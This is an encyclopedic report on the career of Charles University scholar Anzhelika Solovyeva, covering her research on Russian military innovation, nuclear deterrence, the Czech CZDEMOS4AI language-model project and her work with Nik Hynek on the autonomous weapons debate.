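# Anzhelika Solovyeva: career and research on military technology, arms control and autonomous weapons

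## Education, university posts and current projects

Anzhelika Solovyeva is an assistant professor and deputy head of the Department of Security Studies at Charles University in Prague. She studies military technology, particularly how governments, armed forces and campaign groups come to regard a weapon as necessary, dangerous or forbidden. She now publishes as Angelika Suchanová. Her Charles University staff profile, *Mgr. Angelika Suchanová, Ph.D.*, lists specialities including arms control and disarmament, the military use of artificial intelligence, nuclear deterrence, Russia's approach to military innovation, and autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

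Security studies is the branch of political science that studies threats and how states and other organisations respond to them. During the Cold War it focused mainly on war between states and the nuclear weapons meant to deter it. The field has since expanded to include terrorism, disinformation and the safety of individuals. Some of its scholars, including Solovyeva, ask how far a threat depends on the way people argue about it rather than on the thing itself. She describes her main interest as the "political construction" of warfare technologies.

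The term "revolution in military affairs" recurs in Solovyeva's work. It means a change in how armies fight that comes from new technology combined with new doctrine and organisation. Technology alone is not enough. In 1940 France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany had done more to train its commanders to use them together. *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which she wrote with her former doctoral supervisor, Nik Hynek, places military AI within a new revolution of this kind.

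Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, development or use of weapons. States usually negotiate such limits for their own security, each accepting a ceiling because its rival does too. Under the New START treaty of 2010, for example, the United States and Russia limited themselves to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Humanitarian disarmament aims to ban a type of weapon because of the harm it does to people, usually under pressure from campaign groups. The model case is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Such a ban can go ahead without the largest military powers, which appeals to campaigners but is also what critics usually object to. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty.

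### The doctorate and Nik Hynek

Solovyeva's university profile gives only one detail of her education before the doctorate, the title Mgr., which marks a master's-level degree in Czechia. She took up the doctoral topic "Political Construction of Warfare Technology" in 2017 with Hynek as supervisor, according to Charles University's *Assigned dissertation topics*. She later narrowed the topic to Russia, and on 19 September 2022 she defended *The Construction of Warfare Technology in Russian Military Thinking*, a thesis in International Relations on Russian strategic culture (a state's lasting habits of thought about war and the use of force) and military innovation. Hynek was still her supervisor, according to Charles University's *Defended dissertation theses*, and the examiners were Jan Eichler and Vít Střítecký. Střítecký heads the department in which Solovyeva is now deputy head, according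 to *Vít Střítecký*, a profile published by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism.

Hynek, who is relevant to almost all of the rest of this report, is a professor in the same department and has a doctorate in security studies and international politics from the University of Bradford. He has held visiting posts at Columbia University, the London School of Economics and Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *Nikola Hynek*. His habilitation, the Central European qualification for senior academic posts, is in the theory of politics, and his full professorship is in political and cultural geography, according to an author biography, AbeBooks' *Nik Hynek*.

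Professor Nikola Hynek's Charles University profile lists publications on subjects ranging from Japanese human security and the Czech part in the war in Afghanistan to nuclear disarmament. In recent years he has also published, with other co-authors, on public attitudes to drones, deepfakes and AI in journalism. Two of his 2018 articles bear directly on Solovyeva's career. One is about the politics of humanitarian weapons bans. The other sets out a "power-analytical approach" to the agreements and institutions through which states manage security, and the same phrase is the subtitle of the first book he and Solovyeva wrote together, in 2020. The approach therefore seems to have been his first, although their first joint article also came out in 2018 and they have shared the credit since. She wrote eight of the eleven publications on her profile with him. The main exceptions are her 2024 book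 on technology in Russian strategic culture and a 2023 article on Moscow's view of nuclear deterrence.

### From lecturer to deputy head

Solovyeva began teaching well before she received her doctorate. Since 2018, a year after she took up her thesis topic, she has taught two master's courses, Strategic Studies and Arms Control and Disarmament. The first deals with the use or threat of force for political ends, and the second with how states agree to limit weapons. Charles Explorer, the university's online catalogue of its research and teaching, appears to list Hynek on both courses too. In 2022 she added Human Security, a course on the approach that puts the safety of people, rather than the state, at the centre. Humanitarian disarmament draws on the same idea.

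Author notes help to date Solovyeva's promotion from lecturer to assistant professor. An undated note on Alibris, *Anzhelika Solovyeva*, describes her as a PhD student and lecturer, and as a doctoral researcher at Periculum, a Charles University centre of excellence whose programme is titled "Human-Machine Nexus and Its Implications for International Order". The note in her 2022 book with Hynek still lists her as a lecturer, specialising in strategic studies. By May 2024 she was assistant professor and deputy head, according to University of Chicago Press' *Anzhelika Solovyeva*. The promotion probably followed her doctorate, though no public record gives the exact date.

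In September 2025 she also examined a master's thesis, *On 'Standing in Solidarity With the African States'*, which compares Russia's declared strategy in Africa with its actual one. The student was on an international master's programme in security, intelligence and strategic studies, of which Střítecký is the founding director.

### Research projects and the journal *AI & Society*

Charles University has changed its description of her outside work several times, and the versions give a rough chronology of it. The version that seems to be the oldest was still online in December 2025. It lists her at the Centre for Media Studies as well as in her own department, and describes her as a researcher at the Central European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded project that studies disinformation. It also mentions an invitation from the BBC to comment on AI in the defence industry. It does not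 yet mention an editorship, and it does not include nuclear deterrence among her specialities.

The September 2025 version of her Charles University profile no longer mentions the media observatory or the media studies post. It adds the editorship, a link with Oxford's Global Security Programme and "engagement with the European Defence Agency", the EU body that helps member states develop military capabilities together. By January 2026 the profile had also dropped the BBC and the defence agency. These omissions are weak evidence that the roles have ended, since universities shorten profiles for many reasons. The versions do suggest that the media observatory belongs to an earlier stage of her career and that the BBC commentary and the defence agency contact were occasional. No version gives details of what she did for the agency.

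Solovyeva contributed as a "narrative investigator" to Global AI Narratives, a project on how different cultures imagine intelligent machines that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ran at the University of Cambridge. She and Hynek wrote the Russian chapter of *Imagining AI*, a 2023 Oxford University Press volume on the same theme.

Since 2025 she has been an associate editor of *AI & Society*, a journal based in Britain in which she and Hynek had already published two articles on autonomous weapons. She and five co-authors wrote its December 2025 editorial, *The machine in the manuscript* (Shin, Suchanová and colleagues, 2025), a six-page piece about the dilemmas that AI in scholarly publishing creates for journal editors.

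### CZDEMOS4AI

Her largest current commitment is a national project to align a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with the needs of Czech society, and it has little to do with weapons. According to her profile, she leads one of the core teams. The profile's description of the project fits CZDEMOS4AI, which the Technology Agency of the Czech Republic is supporting with CZK 125 million (roughly €5 million) to the end of 2029. Hynek is the principal investigator. The team at the Faculty of Social Sciences also includes Solovyeva, Střítecký and Petr Špelda, who heads the technical platform, according to Charles University's *Beneficent Multi-Agent AI Avatar in a Small Democratic Society (CZDEMOS4AI)*. The wider consortium includes four more faculties of the university, Masaryk University, the Institute of State and Law, the polling company Ipsos, the Czech News Agency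 (ČTK) and several technology firms.

*Umělá inteligence ve službách občanů* (2025), Charles University's press release announcing the project, describes four planned assistants. One will help teachers and students put historical events in context. Another will answer questions asked in everyday Czech about Czech law, using documents going back to 1918. A third, for mental health, will help with diagnosis and advice on risky digital behaviour. Solovyeva works on the security and media assistant, which is meant to provide balanced and factual information in a crisis.

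In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to act in line with the goals and values of the people it serves. Hynek used the word in that broad sense when the project began. Špelda gave it a more local meaning: the assistants' answers should agree with facts, practices and norms that reflect the state of knowledge and good practice in the Czech setting. Anyone can check a fact, such as the date of a flood, against a record. Confirming a practice, such as how Czech clinics refer patients, takes an expert. Norms are harder still to check because Czechs disagree about, for example, what counts as balanced reporting.

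The project responds to such disagreement with a procedure its members call "open democracy", which involves dialogue about values, transparency and public participation in decisions about AI. In the 2025 press release, the team promises to preserve "democratically expressed public preferences" as it tests and extends the prototypes. Anetta Jedličková, who chairs the project's ethics board, argued in a Charles University interview, *Anetta Jedličková* (2025), that AI can support these principles but needs constant supervision. It remains unclear what the team would do if the public preferred an answer that the experts thought false.

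Špelda favours building a new model over using a commercial one because companies do not develop their models primarily for this kind of alignment, which makes the models hard to use safely in a national setting. He repeated the point at the project's conference in Prague on 8 June 2026, and added that specialists in public administration should help build the models because a state is only as resilient as its experts. *Local, verifiable, under human oversight* (2026), from prg.ai, describes the conference; prg.ai is an association in the consortium and handles the project's publicity.

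This argument concerns companies' aims and does not establish that their models answer Czech questions badly. A company can meet a standard without aiming for it, and the team has so far published no measured comparison. The case for control is stronger. A public body that chooses the documents used to produce an answer can trace a mistake to its source, which it can rarely do with a commercial model. At the same conference, the government's commissioner for AI, Lukáš Kačena, described a future state that runs on its own language models and can trace every decision.

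Building a model locally does not fix every fault, however. Ján Matejka of the Institute of State and Law leads work on the legal assistant and is building it on about 300,000 legal documents. He insists that law leaves no room for probabilistic answers, but his team has found that the model can give markedly different, even contradictory, answers to the same question. Language models normally choose each next word by probability, whether they are built in Prague or California. Matejka's group has made it a founding principle that users must be able to audit the sources, which helps lawyers catch wrong answers but does not stop the model from giving them.

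At the history workshop, the model struggled to interpret questions from members of the public, who phrased them differently from experts. Čeněk Pýcha's team at the Faculty of Arts will use the findings to revise its sources and the instructions it gives the model. At the mental health workshop, professionals who work with digital addictions ranked transparent development and access from several devices as their top needs.

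### The security and media assistant

Solovyeva is developing the security and media assistant with Martin Čmejrek of the Czech company MAMA AI and with ČTK. They intend it for situations in which verified information tends to get lost, such as the 2024 floods, the war in Ukraine and the Green Deal, the European Union's climate policy programme.

MAMA AI and the university's Faculty of Mathematics and Physics built the assistant's underlying model, which can draw on ČTK's database as well as its training when it composes an answer. According to Martin Popel of the faculty, experts evaluate the output first, then participating members of the public, and finally an AI system. Using ČTK's reports helps in a crisis, when rumours spread quickly, because the reports are dated and an editor is responsible for them. But because the assistant relies on one newsroom, it is also likely to repeat that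 newsroom's errors and omissions.

As of June 2026, the team was testing it on the floods, which struck the country in September 2024. They are a sensible first case because the main facts are settled and the agency covered the floods daily. They are probably also the easiest of the three subjects. Much of the public dispute over Ukraine or the Green Deal is about blame, cost and fairness, which a database of verified reports can inform but not settle. A good result on the floods would therefore be weak evidence that it can handle the harder subjects.

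The early results suggest that the assistant gives more specific answers than the usual tools, but the June account does not name those tools or include any figures or sample questions. Specific answers are useful to someone who needs to know which road is closed, but they can still be wrong, and the team promises accuracy. No later results appear to be public. The team does not aim to compete with the large commercial models, and presents the assistant as an approach to national development that others could copy.

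## Russian strategic culture and military technology

Most of the work Solovyeva has published without Hynek is about Russia. In her doctoral thesis, she asked whether, and how far, Russian ideas and practices over the past 150 years amount to a distinct way of adopting new weapons. She turned the thesis into a book, *Technology in Russian Strategic Culture* (2024), which Charles University's Karolinum Press offers as a free e-book. She argues in the book that Russia has its own approach, which has lasted through the empire, the Soviet Union and the present state.

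### What strategic culture means

The American political scientist Jack Snyder introduced the term "strategic culture" in a 1977 report on Soviet nuclear policy for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. American planners had tended to assume that Soviet leaders would reason about a limited nuclear war much as they did, holding back their largest strikes to bargain. Snyder argued that Soviet history and institutions had given Soviet officials different habits of thought, so they might not hold back.

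Scholars still disagree about what strategic culture includes. The strategist Colin Gray counted a state's behaviour as part of its culture. Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied the military texts of Ming China, objected that this makes the theory impossible to test, because if a decision to attack is part of the culture, the culture cannot also be its cause. Fomin (2023), in *Strategic culture as a meaning-making system*, tries to move past the dispute by using the philosopher Charles Peirce's theory of signs to describe how ideas, artefacts and behaviour relate.

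Johnston's objection matters for Solovyeva's argument because she studies both what Russians wrote about weapons and what they did with them. To show that culture shaped a weapons purchase, she needs evidence that officers held the relevant ideas beforehand, and some reason to think that people with other ideas would have bought something else.

### The sources and the model

Her evidence comes from Russian archives and ten expert interviews, and includes two military journals that together cover most of the period. The imperial War Ministry founded *Voennyi Sbornik* ("Military Collection") in 1858, two years after Russia lost the Crimean War. *Voennaya Mysl'* ("Military Thought") is the journal of the Ministry of Defence, and the Soviet authorities restricted it to officers for much of the Cold War.

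Journals like these are a good record of what officers were willing to argue in front of their colleagues. They are less useful for explaining why a minister signed a contract, and censorship affected them unevenly. For example, an officer writing in 1950 could not contradict Stalin's view of war, so a lack of debate that year does not show that officers agreed.

Solovyeva guided the analysis with six arguments drawn from earlier writing on Russia, her interviews and, in part, her own knowledge. The last two came from her theoretical discussion. The interviews cannot independently confirm arguments that came from them. If an expert tells her that Russia innovates only after a shock, for example, citing the same expert as evidence only repeats that opinion. The journals are the better test because their contributors wrote without her questions in mind.

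Her model presents three options, drawn as a triangle, for a technological latecomer, a state whose rival already has a better weapon. The latecomer can match the rival by building or buying the same weapon. It can offset the rival's advantage by other means, as a country without a strong navy might lay mines instead of building battleships. Or it can seek limits on the weapon through diplomacy. A latecomer can do all three at once, and a treaty that slows its rival also gives it time to catch up.

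The model also includes what Solovyeva calls strategic cultural frames, which are shared ways of interpreting a situation that make some options look more sensible than others. She applies the model to three weapons, one from each of the last three centuries.

### Rifles after the Crimean War

Spiral grooves inside a rifle's barrel spin the bullet, which keeps it accurate over a long distance. A breech-loading rifle takes its cartridge at the rear of the barrel, so a soldier can reload lying down instead of standing to ram a charge down the muzzle. Most Russian infantry fought the Crimean War of 1853–56 with smoothbore muskets, which were of little use beyond about 200 metres. British and French soldiers with rifles could hit Russian troops from well outside that range.

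Russia had difficulty matching its rivals' rifles. The army adopted a muzzle-loading rifle in 1856, although Prussia already had a breech-loader in service. In the late 1860s it went through several breech-loading designs, including the Krnka, a cheap conversion of existing rifles, and the American Berdan. When Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1877, many of its soldiers still carried the Krnka. At Plevna, Ottoman infantry with American-made rifles outranged them and inflicted very heavy losses.

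The army relied on numbers and morale to offset the gap. An 1874 law made men of all classes liable for military service and gave Russia a much larger trained reserve. General Mikhail Dragomirov, the most influential Russian writer on tactics of the time, accepted the new rifles but taught that the will to attack with the bayonet still decided battles.

In 1868 Russia convened a meeting in St Petersburg where governments renounced small exploding bullets. In 1898 Nicholas II called for the conference that met at The Hague the following year, where the Russian delegates proposed freezing military budgets and improvements to rifles and guns. Russia had recently re-equipped its infantry with a magazine rifle, and its ministers were worried about the cost of the quick-firing field guns that other powers were introducing. A freeze would have kept the new rifle from becoming outdated and let Russia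 put off buying the field guns. The other governments rejected the freeze but agreed to ban expanding bullets and shells that spread poison gas.

Neither the 1868 meeting nor the Hague Conference shows Russia trying to limit the breech-loading rifle while it was behind in that technology. The 1868 meeting was closer in time to the Crimean War, but it dealt with exploding bullets, which were a minor weapon. The Hague Conference met more than forty years after the war, when every major army had breech-loaders and the weapon that worried Russian ministers most was a field gun.

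### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear case fits the triangle much better because the Soviet Union took all three options within a few years. It matched the United States with a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of Stalin's secret police, and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Soviet scientists closely followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on.

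A bomb was of limited use to the Soviet Union without a way to deliver it to the United States. In the meantime, the large Soviet army in Europe offset the American lead because it could threaten Washington's allies. The Soviet leadership later concentrated on long-range missiles instead of trying to match the American bomber fleet. The R-7 missile, which first flew its full range in August 1957, put Sputnik into orbit that October.

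In June 1946 the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko presented the United Nations with a draft convention that would have banned making or using atomic weapons and required states to destroy their existing stocks within three months. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. The American plan put international control and inspection before disarmament, and the two governments never agreed on the order. The Soviet Union also backed the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, a worldwide petition for a ban.

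The 1946 Soviet proposal for a ban may have been a cover for the Soviet bomb programme. It was also a reasonable hedge, because Stalin would have gained from a ban if the Americans had accepted one and lost little when they did not. The Soviet attitude to limits changed once the two sides were roughly equal, and in 1972 Moscow signed the SALT agreement, which capped missile launchers on both sides.

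### Precision-guided weapons

A precision-guided weapon steers itself to a target using guidance such as a laser or satellite signals. The ones American forces used against Iraq in 1991 made up less than a tenth of the bombs dropped, but they destroyed bridges, bunkers and headquarters with far fewer aircraft than would have been needed before. The war alarmed Russian officers because Iraq's large army had mostly Soviet equipment.

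Russia could not afford to match the United States in the 1990s. It made a serious effort to do so only after its 2008 war with Georgia. Russia won that war, but the fighting exposed its poor communications and shortage of guided weapons. In October 2015, Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria, about 1,500 kilometres away. Western analysts had not expected a display on that scale.

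Until then Russia offset its weakness mainly with nuclear weapons. In 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise not to use them first, and its military doctrine of 2000 allowed nuclear use against a large-scale conventional attack in a situation critical to national security. Its diplomats also tried to bring non-nuclear precision weapons into arms control, with modest results. The New START treaty counted long-range ballistic missiles towards its limits whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. This mattered to Russia because the United States was considering conventional warheads for such missiles. The treaty did not limit conventional cruise missiles, which the United States had in far larger numbers.

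### The seven traits

Solovyeva identifies seven traits of Russian military innovation from the three cases. The table explains each trait, with an example from the history of the three weapons.

| Trait | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Russia moves after a rival has shown what a weapon can do | The adoption of rifles after the Crimean War |
| Punctuated | Long slow periods end in short bursts of change | Rearmament after the 2008 war with Georgia |
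| Compensatory | Strength in one area makes up for weakness in another | Greater reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1990s |
| Reluctant | Officers or officials doubt the new technology and delay it | Dragomirov's defence of the bayonet |
| Steered | The state directs innovation from above | Beria's control of the atomic bomb programme |
| Symbolic | Weapons serve as proof of great-power status | The 50-megaton bomb of 1961, too large for practical use |
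| Manpower-balanced | Commanders weigh technology against the number and spirit of their soldiers | Wider conscription alongside the new rifles |

The traits do not apply equally to every weapon. Stalin showed little reluctance about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, although the Soviet military press said very little about nuclear warfare until after his death in 1953. One plausible defence of the argument is that the leadership was eager and the officers were slow, or not free to write, but "Russia" in the list would then sometimes mean the ruler and sometimes the army.

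### Does the model explain Russia's choices?

On its own, the triangle only classifies a latecomer's responses. A latecomer fits the model whether it builds the weapon, avoids building it or tries to ban it, so almost nothing except surrender would contradict the model. Solovyeva uses culture to explain the choice. The frames make certain options attractive, and the seven traits describe the resulting pattern.

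This is an improvement because the traits rule out some outcomes. If Russian officers had adopted a new weapon early, without a foreign example or pressure from above, that would count against at least three of the traits. But Solovyeva drew the traits from the same three cases they are supposed to explain, so a fair test requires a fourth case.

Russia's adoption of drones in the war in Ukraine looks reactive, punctuated and steered. Russia had seen Azerbaijan use drones to destroy Armenian armour in 2020, yet it invaded in 2022 with too few of its own. It then bought Shahed attack drones from Iran, built them in large numbers at a state-backed plant in Tatarstan, and later set up a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. However, many small Russian drone units began with volunteers and private donations, which one would not expect if the process were steered.

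Lack of money is the main rival explanation. A state with less money and weaker industry than its competitor will usually follow and look for cheaper substitutes, whatever its culture, and it has good reason to favour a freeze. Richer states also compensate. The United States relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons in the 1970s to offset the larger Soviet army. The combination of all seven traits might be peculiar to Russia, but three Russian cases cannot show this without a comparison with another country.

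Dima Adamsky made such a comparison in *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), the study on which Solovyeva builds. He examined how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to precision weapons and the sensors and computers that direct them. The Americans developed much of the technology first but were slow to see it as a revolution in military affairs. Soviet theorists, especially those around Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, described the revolution before Soviet industry could supply the equipment. The Israelis used the weapons successfully in battle and were the last to work out the theory. Adamsky traced these differences to culture, including a Soviet preference for broad theory and an Israeli one for improvisation.

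Adamsky's design accounts for differences in national wealth better than Solovyeva's. The Soviet Union was the weakest in advanced electronics but still developed the theory first, so wealth cannot explain the order in which the countries developed it. His result also complicates Solovyeva's "reactive" trait. Ogarkov's officers were responding to American weapons, but they understood the significance of those weapons sooner than most Americans did, so Russia looks reactive in equipment but much less so in ideas. Solovyeva's study has the advantage of covering a longer period. Adamsky's comparison covers a single technological change, so it could not show whether a habit survived from the tsars to Putin.

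Gudrun Persson's *Russian Military Thought* offers some independent support on that point. According to a book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Persson looked for change but found mostly continuity, and Russian military thinking has developed mainly after catastrophic setbacks. This pattern is close to what Solovyeva means by "reactive" and "punctuated". But Persson's subject is military thought in general, so her finding supports the claim of continuity more than the specific list of traits.

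Independent reviews of Solovyeva's book *Technology in Russian Strategic Culture* are hard to find. Stephen Blank of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, wrote the praise printed with the 2025 paperback. He credits her with explaining why Moscow still struggles to get the full value from military technology, as the war in Ukraine shows, and expects the difficulty to persist. Blank knows the subject well, but he was one of the ten experts she interviewed, so his endorsement is not an independent assessment of her findings.

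### Nuclear deterrence and images of robots

Solovyeva returned to nuclear weapons in a 2023 article on Russia's view of deterrence in the *RUSI Journal*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Western writers usually define deterrence as preventing an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker unacceptable harm. Russian official documents use a wider term, "strategic deterrence", which combines nuclear forces with conventional weapons and non-military means such as diplomacy. Russian strategists also expect deterrence to continue after a war has begun, to stop it from escalating or keep other states out.

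A Western government that overlooks this difference could misread a Russian nuclear threat. It might mistake a warning meant to discourage arms deliveries for a sign of imminent attack, or dismiss the warning as a bluff because no attack follows. In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack. The change plainly referred to Ukraine and its Western backers, and it fits Russia's older habit of relying on nuclear weapons to make up for conventional weakness.

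Her chapter with Hynek in *Imagining AI* traces how Russian images of robots, cyborgs and intelligent machines changed with official ideology over about a hundred years. In the 1920s the poet Aleksei Gastev ran an institute in Moscow that trained workers to move with the regularity of machines, and he considered this a liberation. In the early 1950s Soviet publications condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. By 1961 the Communist Party was promoting it in its programme as a tool for building communism.

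Since the Soviet collapse, robots have often served as evidence of Russia's national recovery. In 2017 officials released a video of the humanoid robot FEDOR firing pistols with both hands. Two years later the Russian space agency sent it to the International Space Station, where it spent about two weeks. Its makers then acknowledged that its legs were useless for work in orbit.

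## Joint work with Nik Hynek on autonomous weapons and arms control

Charles University lists eight joint works by Solovyeva and Hynek, published between 2018 and 2023. They are two books, two chapters and four articles. Solovyeva is named first on five of them and Hynek on three, including both books.

Solovyeva and Hynek's collaboration began with a long article that sorted the arguments for and against autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Their 2020 encyclopedia entry, *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, covered the definition, military uses and legal problems more briefly. That year they also published a book on how states come to restrict or ban weapons, with AWS as its last case. Two articles applied the book's method to AWS (2021) and small arms (2022). Their second book, also from 2022, brought together their work on AWS. In 2023 they criticised the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition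 of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on AWS, for "over-securitization", meaning that it raised alarm without bringing a treaty nearer. They also wrote a chapter on Russian images of robots, the only joint work not closely related to the others.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Solovyeva and Hynek (2018), in *Going Beyond the “Killer Robots” Debate*, begin with the definitions of the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which both cover any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself. Their own definition is narrower and covers only weapons that can operate without human control or supervision in open and changing surroundings, make their own decisions to target and kill, and serve in both attack and defence. These weapons also run on AI and may be able to learn.

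This leaves out several weapons that can already fire by themselves. The US Navy's Phalanx gun shoots at incoming missiles without an order, but it is purely defensive and targets objects. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun has a mode in which it treats any person it detects in the demilitarised zone as a target. Solovyeva and Hynek call it a precursor because identifying targets is very simple in a zone that nobody may enter. Drones such as the Predator are also excluded because a crew chooses their targets.

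The narrow definition keeps the discussion on the weapons that raise the hardest questions. But a government could support a ban on AWS in this sense and still build almost everything it wants. Critics made this point about the British Ministry of Defence's 2011 definition, which required a machine to understand higher-level intent and so covered only weapons of the distant future.

In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Taddeo and Blanchard compared the definitions used by states and international organisations and found that these focus on different features, which makes agreement on rules harder. They proposed a value-neutral definition based on autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose of use.

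### Predictability

Solovyeva and Hynek divide the debate into six dilemmas, and for each they give the case against autonomous weapon systems and the reply to it. The dilemmas concern predictability, the loss of human judgement in decisions to kill, the treatment of enemies as objects, soldiers who fight alongside machines, strategy, and law. They put predictability first because much of the rest depends on it.

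A designer can give a weapon fixed rules or let it learn, and both options cause problems. A weapon with fixed rules acts on what its programmers foresaw. If they programmed it to treat a raised rifle as a threat, it might attack a soldier holding up a rifle to surrender. A person would notice the white cloth tied to the barrel and know that it mattered more than the gun, but it is hard to program a computer to recognize which details are relevant. The weapon's picture of the scene may also be wrong, because dust, darkness and explosions interfere with sensors and battlefields differ from test ranges.

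A weapon that learns could cope better with surprises, but its rules would change during use, so nobody could confidently predict what it would do. It might even overwrite the parts of its program that reflect the laws of war.

Other problems affect both kinds of software. A large program can have millions of lines, written by teams in which no one knows the whole program, and hackers can exploit its errors. Machines also decide far faster than people can intervene. The roboticist Noel Sharkey considers it scientifically impossible to predict what will happen when two hostile systems meet, each running software unknown to the other side.

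Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that every weapon can malfunction, and that militants have already hacked Predator drones. They add that human soldiers are also unpredictable, because they panic, tire and disobey orders, and that software could remove some of that variation. They also deny that any machine is independent of people. In their view, a machine that seems to choose is carrying out a choice that a programmer made earlier.

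The comparison with soldiers is fair but incomplete. A software fault is present in every copy of a weapon, while a frightened soldier makes one mistake in one place. However, engineers can test the same software in thousands of simulated battles, which no army can do with a recruit. The claim that programmers make the machine's choice in advance is weaker, because it is hard to see how they could do so without foreseeing what the machine would learn.

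Current practice also blurs the original choice between rules written by hand and a system that keeps learning in the field. Developers usually train an image-recognition system on large numbers of pictures and freeze it before installing it in a weapon. It does not change after that, but its mistakes in unfamiliar scenes are still difficult to anticipate because nobody wrote its rules by hand. Commanders can reduce the risk by limiting where, when and against what they use the weapon, though each limit takes it further from the full autonomy in the 2018 definition.

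### The other five dilemmas

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that killing requires human judgement. A combatant who is wounded or surrendering has legal protection, a guerrilla may look like a civilian, and soldiers can show mercy or refuse an unlawful order. Supporters, most prominently the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, answer that fear, anger and revenge also drive soldiers to commit atrocities, while a machine has none of these emotions and could record violations by either side. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can express the laws of war in software. Opponents say they cannot, because applying the law takes interpretation.

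A related worry is that autonomous weapons would reduce people to targets. Someone would decide in advance which features make a person liable to attack, and nobody would consider the individual who had them. Supporters point out that artillery and buried bombs already kill strangers at a distance and that a victim is no better off being attacked by a human. More accurate weapons might also spare bystanders. This addresses the concern about suffering better than the concern about dignity, which is that a human should make each decision to kill. But those who hold that view need to explain why they accept long-range artillery.

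Military robots may endanger the soldiers who fight alongside them. A robot can cost from $100,000 to several million dollars, so commanders might send people to recover one. Soldiers also sometimes grow attached to robots and take risks to save them. Leaders might even start a war expecting machines to win it, then have to send troops when the machines fail. The counterargument is that robots take over dull, dirty and dangerous work. The war in Ukraine supports this, since ground robots there carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. But operators steer most of them by remote control, so the benefit does not depend on autonomy.

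The strategic case against autonomous weapons is that they would make war easier to start and harder to control. Leaders who expect few casualties face less opposition at home. The weapons need no rare materials, so they could spread to terrorists. Two fast automated defences might also start a war by accident. The strategic case for the weapons is that one soldier could direct many machines, and that a weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal. The most hopeful supporters imagine wars fought only by robots, with purely economic losses, but this seems unlikely because the side whose robots lost could still send people. The argument about jamming has held up much better, since jamming is the main reason drone makers in Ukraine have added autonomy.

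The legal dilemma concerns compliance with the laws of war and responsibility for violations. These laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Critics doubt that a machine can make such judgements. They also foresee a "responsibility gap", in which designers, manufacturers and commanders each have some part in an unlawful killing but none controls it enough to be guilty. Inspectors would also struggle, because an autonomous weapon can look identical to a remotely controlled one and its owner could change the software within minutes of a visit.

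Supporters respond that courts should judge each weapon and use on its merits, and that a human always launches the machine. But that person may not be guilty of a war crime, which generally requires intent or knowledge. An officer who had good reason to trust the weapon may have had neither. The state would still be responsible under international law, but it would pay compensation and nobody would go to prison.

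Solovyeva and Hynek decline to take sides. They pair opposing arguments rather than opposing camps, and leave readers to reach their own position. This makes the article a useful overview of the debate, but strong and weak arguments get similar treatment. The wording is also less neutral than this approach. In four of the six dilemmas, the reply to the critics begins under a heading that labels their case "biased framing", and in the conclusion Solovyeva and Hynek complain of Hollywood myths and alarmist language.

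### Autonomous weapons in use

In 2018 Solovyeva and Hynek wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", a judgement they took from a 2015 article by the political scientist James Walsh. Israel had for years been selling the Harpy, a flying bomb that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. The Harpy meets the American definition but probably not Solovyeva and Hynek's, because it reacts to a single kind of signal and needs no AI.

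The first attack by autonomous weapons may have taken place in Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters there without direct human control. The head of the manufacturer said the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. No one has established whether the drones were in autonomous mode.

By 2025, Ukrainian and Russian forces were flying drones that could finish an attack by themselves after a pilot locked them on to a target. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for targets and choose among them with an onboard computer. If the description is accurate, the V2U comes close to meeting the 2018 definition. But the source is a party to the war, and a drone's capabilities do not show how often its users rely on them.

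Most military AI still helps people make decisions. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage, and it has grown into a system that helps commanders find and select targets. NATO bought a version in 2025. *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, from the University of Texas ethics programme Ethics Unwrapped, discusses a book on the project. In *AI, Automation, and War*, Anthony King argues that armed forces mainly use AI to augment human judgement rather than replace it, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*.

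Whether fully autonomous weapons exist in 2026 therefore depends partly on the definition. Bareis and Bächle note in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by the term and what they can do. Such weapons have existed for decades under the American definition. A few drones may now meet Solovyeva and Hynek's definition, but there is little public evidence of their regular use.

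### The power-analytical approach

The 2018 article is about the merits of a ban, but their other joint work is mostly about why states ban some weapons and not others. In political science, a "regime" is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that govern an issue. Regime theory developed largely around trade and the environment, and in *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament* (2020) Solovyeva and Hynek argue that this made it poorly suited to studying weapons. They propose studying regimes by examining the kinds of power at work in them.

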